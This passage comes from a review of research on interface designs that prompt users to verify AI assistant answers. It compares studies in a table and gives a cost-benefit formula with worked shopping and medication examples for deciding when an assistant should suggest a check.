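That is a high rate of voluntary checking, possibly because the button was right there and everyone had agreed to help test a new assistant. Every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether people would have clicked less often on true answers, or whether the button would have made them doubt good advice. The design also requires the button to provide an independent check, not a second answer from the same model.

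*LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (KAIST, 2026) presents a prototype, the Thinking-box, that adds prompts to individual sentences of an AI answer. The prompts are based on common kinds of fabrication and encourage readers to check line by line and judge the answer themselves. In a test with 16 people, the prompts helped them filter out distorted claims better, but required more time and effort than an AI that judged the answer for them. The prompts interrupt the text uniformly, so correct sentences get as much attention as wrong ones.

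The table compares the main designs.

| Design | More checking? | Aimed at errors? | Effect on accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shading (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Doubled on the hard question | More time, mostly on the hard question |
| Confidence labels (Warren and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Lost trust after confident errors |
| Links (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance*) | Some people clicked | No | Better, especially on wrong answers | 10 to 30 more seconds without an explanation |
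| Source paragraphs (Irons and colleagues) | Required by the task | Not measured | Similar to the full article | Less time than the full article |
| Forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Better on wrong answers, no overall gain | System seemed more complex |
| Check button (Liao and Sundar) | Nearly half clicked by choice | Every answer was false | Less belief in false claims | Effect on true answers unknown |
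| Thinking-box (KAIST) | Yes, line by line | No | Better filtering of false claims | More time and effort |

Only the shading has direct evidence that it led people to check where it matters. The diagram of reasoning tested by Villavicencio and colleagues may have had a similar effect, but the data are less consistent.

### Is added friction worth it?

In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that assistants need more friction, the designers' term for anything that slows a user down. In their view, smooth and complete answers satisfy people's wish for certainty too early, and people who never struggle with a subject don't build the knowledge they need to spot later errors. They propose having several AI systems argue in front of the user, who then has to decide between them.

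Xu and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and they did not test the proposal on users. Based on the earlier figures for leading models, a second model would contradict only about 40% of the first one's errors. A system told to disagree would object to every error, but also to every correct answer.

The most obvious drawback of friction is that it wastes users' time when the answer is right. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and a design adds 20 seconds to every answer, users spend more than six extra minutes for each wrong answer they meet, whether or not they catch it. Xu and colleagues accept that low effort makes sense for simple, low-stakes questions, so the dispute is about where to add friction.

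People may also get used to warnings. If 19 out of 20 are needless, it is reasonable to get into the habit of ignoring them, but people will then ignore the one that matters too. Warnings that appear rarely and are usually justified should hold people's attention for longer.

Users don't always like the designs that help them. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who gave a system higher ratings for trust and for wanting to use it tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. That could be because people who don't notice errors have no reason to rate the system lower. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people rated the fullest answers as the best justified, even though they did better with links alone when the AI was wrong.

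Companies therefore have little commercial reason to slow people down or send them to another website, especially if a rival's assistant just answers. Xu and colleagues see the same preference in research. Their software classified 1,223 papers on how people interact with AI, and put 67.3% of the 2026 papers in a category for making systems easier and faster to use and 13.1% in one for protecting human judgment. Companies do have some incentive the other way, since confident errors reduced trust in a chatbot in Warren and colleagues' experiment, but an error can only reduce trust this way if users discover it.

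None of the experiments on these designs appears to have tracked people's ordinary use of an assistant for weeks or months. KAIST describes the Thinking-box as building long-term habits of checking, but a study in which 16 people compared interfaces can't establish that. Agarwal and Sen's browser extension changed Google's results pages for two weeks, and a similar one could mark doubtful AI answers for a random half of its users. If it ran for six months and left some doubtful answers unmarked at random, researchers could see whether marks still led people to visit other sites as often in the last month as in the first.

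### When should an assistant prompt a check?

The value-of-checking formula needs two additions before an assistant can use it. Some people will ignore the prompt, and everyone spends a moment reading it. Let r be the share of prompts that lead to a check the user wouldn't otherwise have made, and k the time it takes to read one. With p, d, L and c as before, a prompt is worthwhile when

r × [(1 − p) × d × L − c] > k

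In the shop example, a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes, while checking the website takes one minute and exposes 80% of errors. Suppose that reading a prompt takes five seconds and that half of the prompts lead to a check, roughly the rate of voluntary checking in Liao and Sundar's experiment. The assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and its software marks 15 answers, 6 of which are wrong, as in the earlier example.

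| Policy, per 100 answers | Prompts | Extra checks | Errors caught | Time saved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on every answer | 100 | 50 | 4 | 22 minutes |
| Prompt only on marked answers | 15 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 39 minutes |
| Prompt on every answer, but users act on only 10% | 100 | 10 | 0.8 | 2 minutes lost |

Prompting people to check every answer catches more errors at first, but they spend so much time checking right answers that prompting selectively saves nearly twice as much. If people then learn to ignore the prompts, prompting on every answer becomes worse than never prompting. For a question like this, the assistant should prompt only when the chance of an error is above about 7%.

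The answer is different for the person with the blood-pressure tablet. Suppose avoiding a bad drug interaction is worth ten hours of effort, and consulting the leaflet or a pharmacist takes five minutes and exposes 80% of errors. Even for an unmarked answer, which has a 4.7% chance of being wrong, that check is worth almost 23 minutes. On these figures, the assistant should prompt the person to check whenever the chance of an error is above about 1.1%, which includes every answer of this kind, marked or not.

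An assistant can usually tell a question about medicine from one about opening hours, even though it can't know exactly how much an error would harm a particular user. It can also ask about things that affect the risk, such as whether the person takes water tablets. When it then prompts the user to check, it should name a source, because "please verify this answer" leaves the user to choose one, and the easiest choice is to ask the assistant again.
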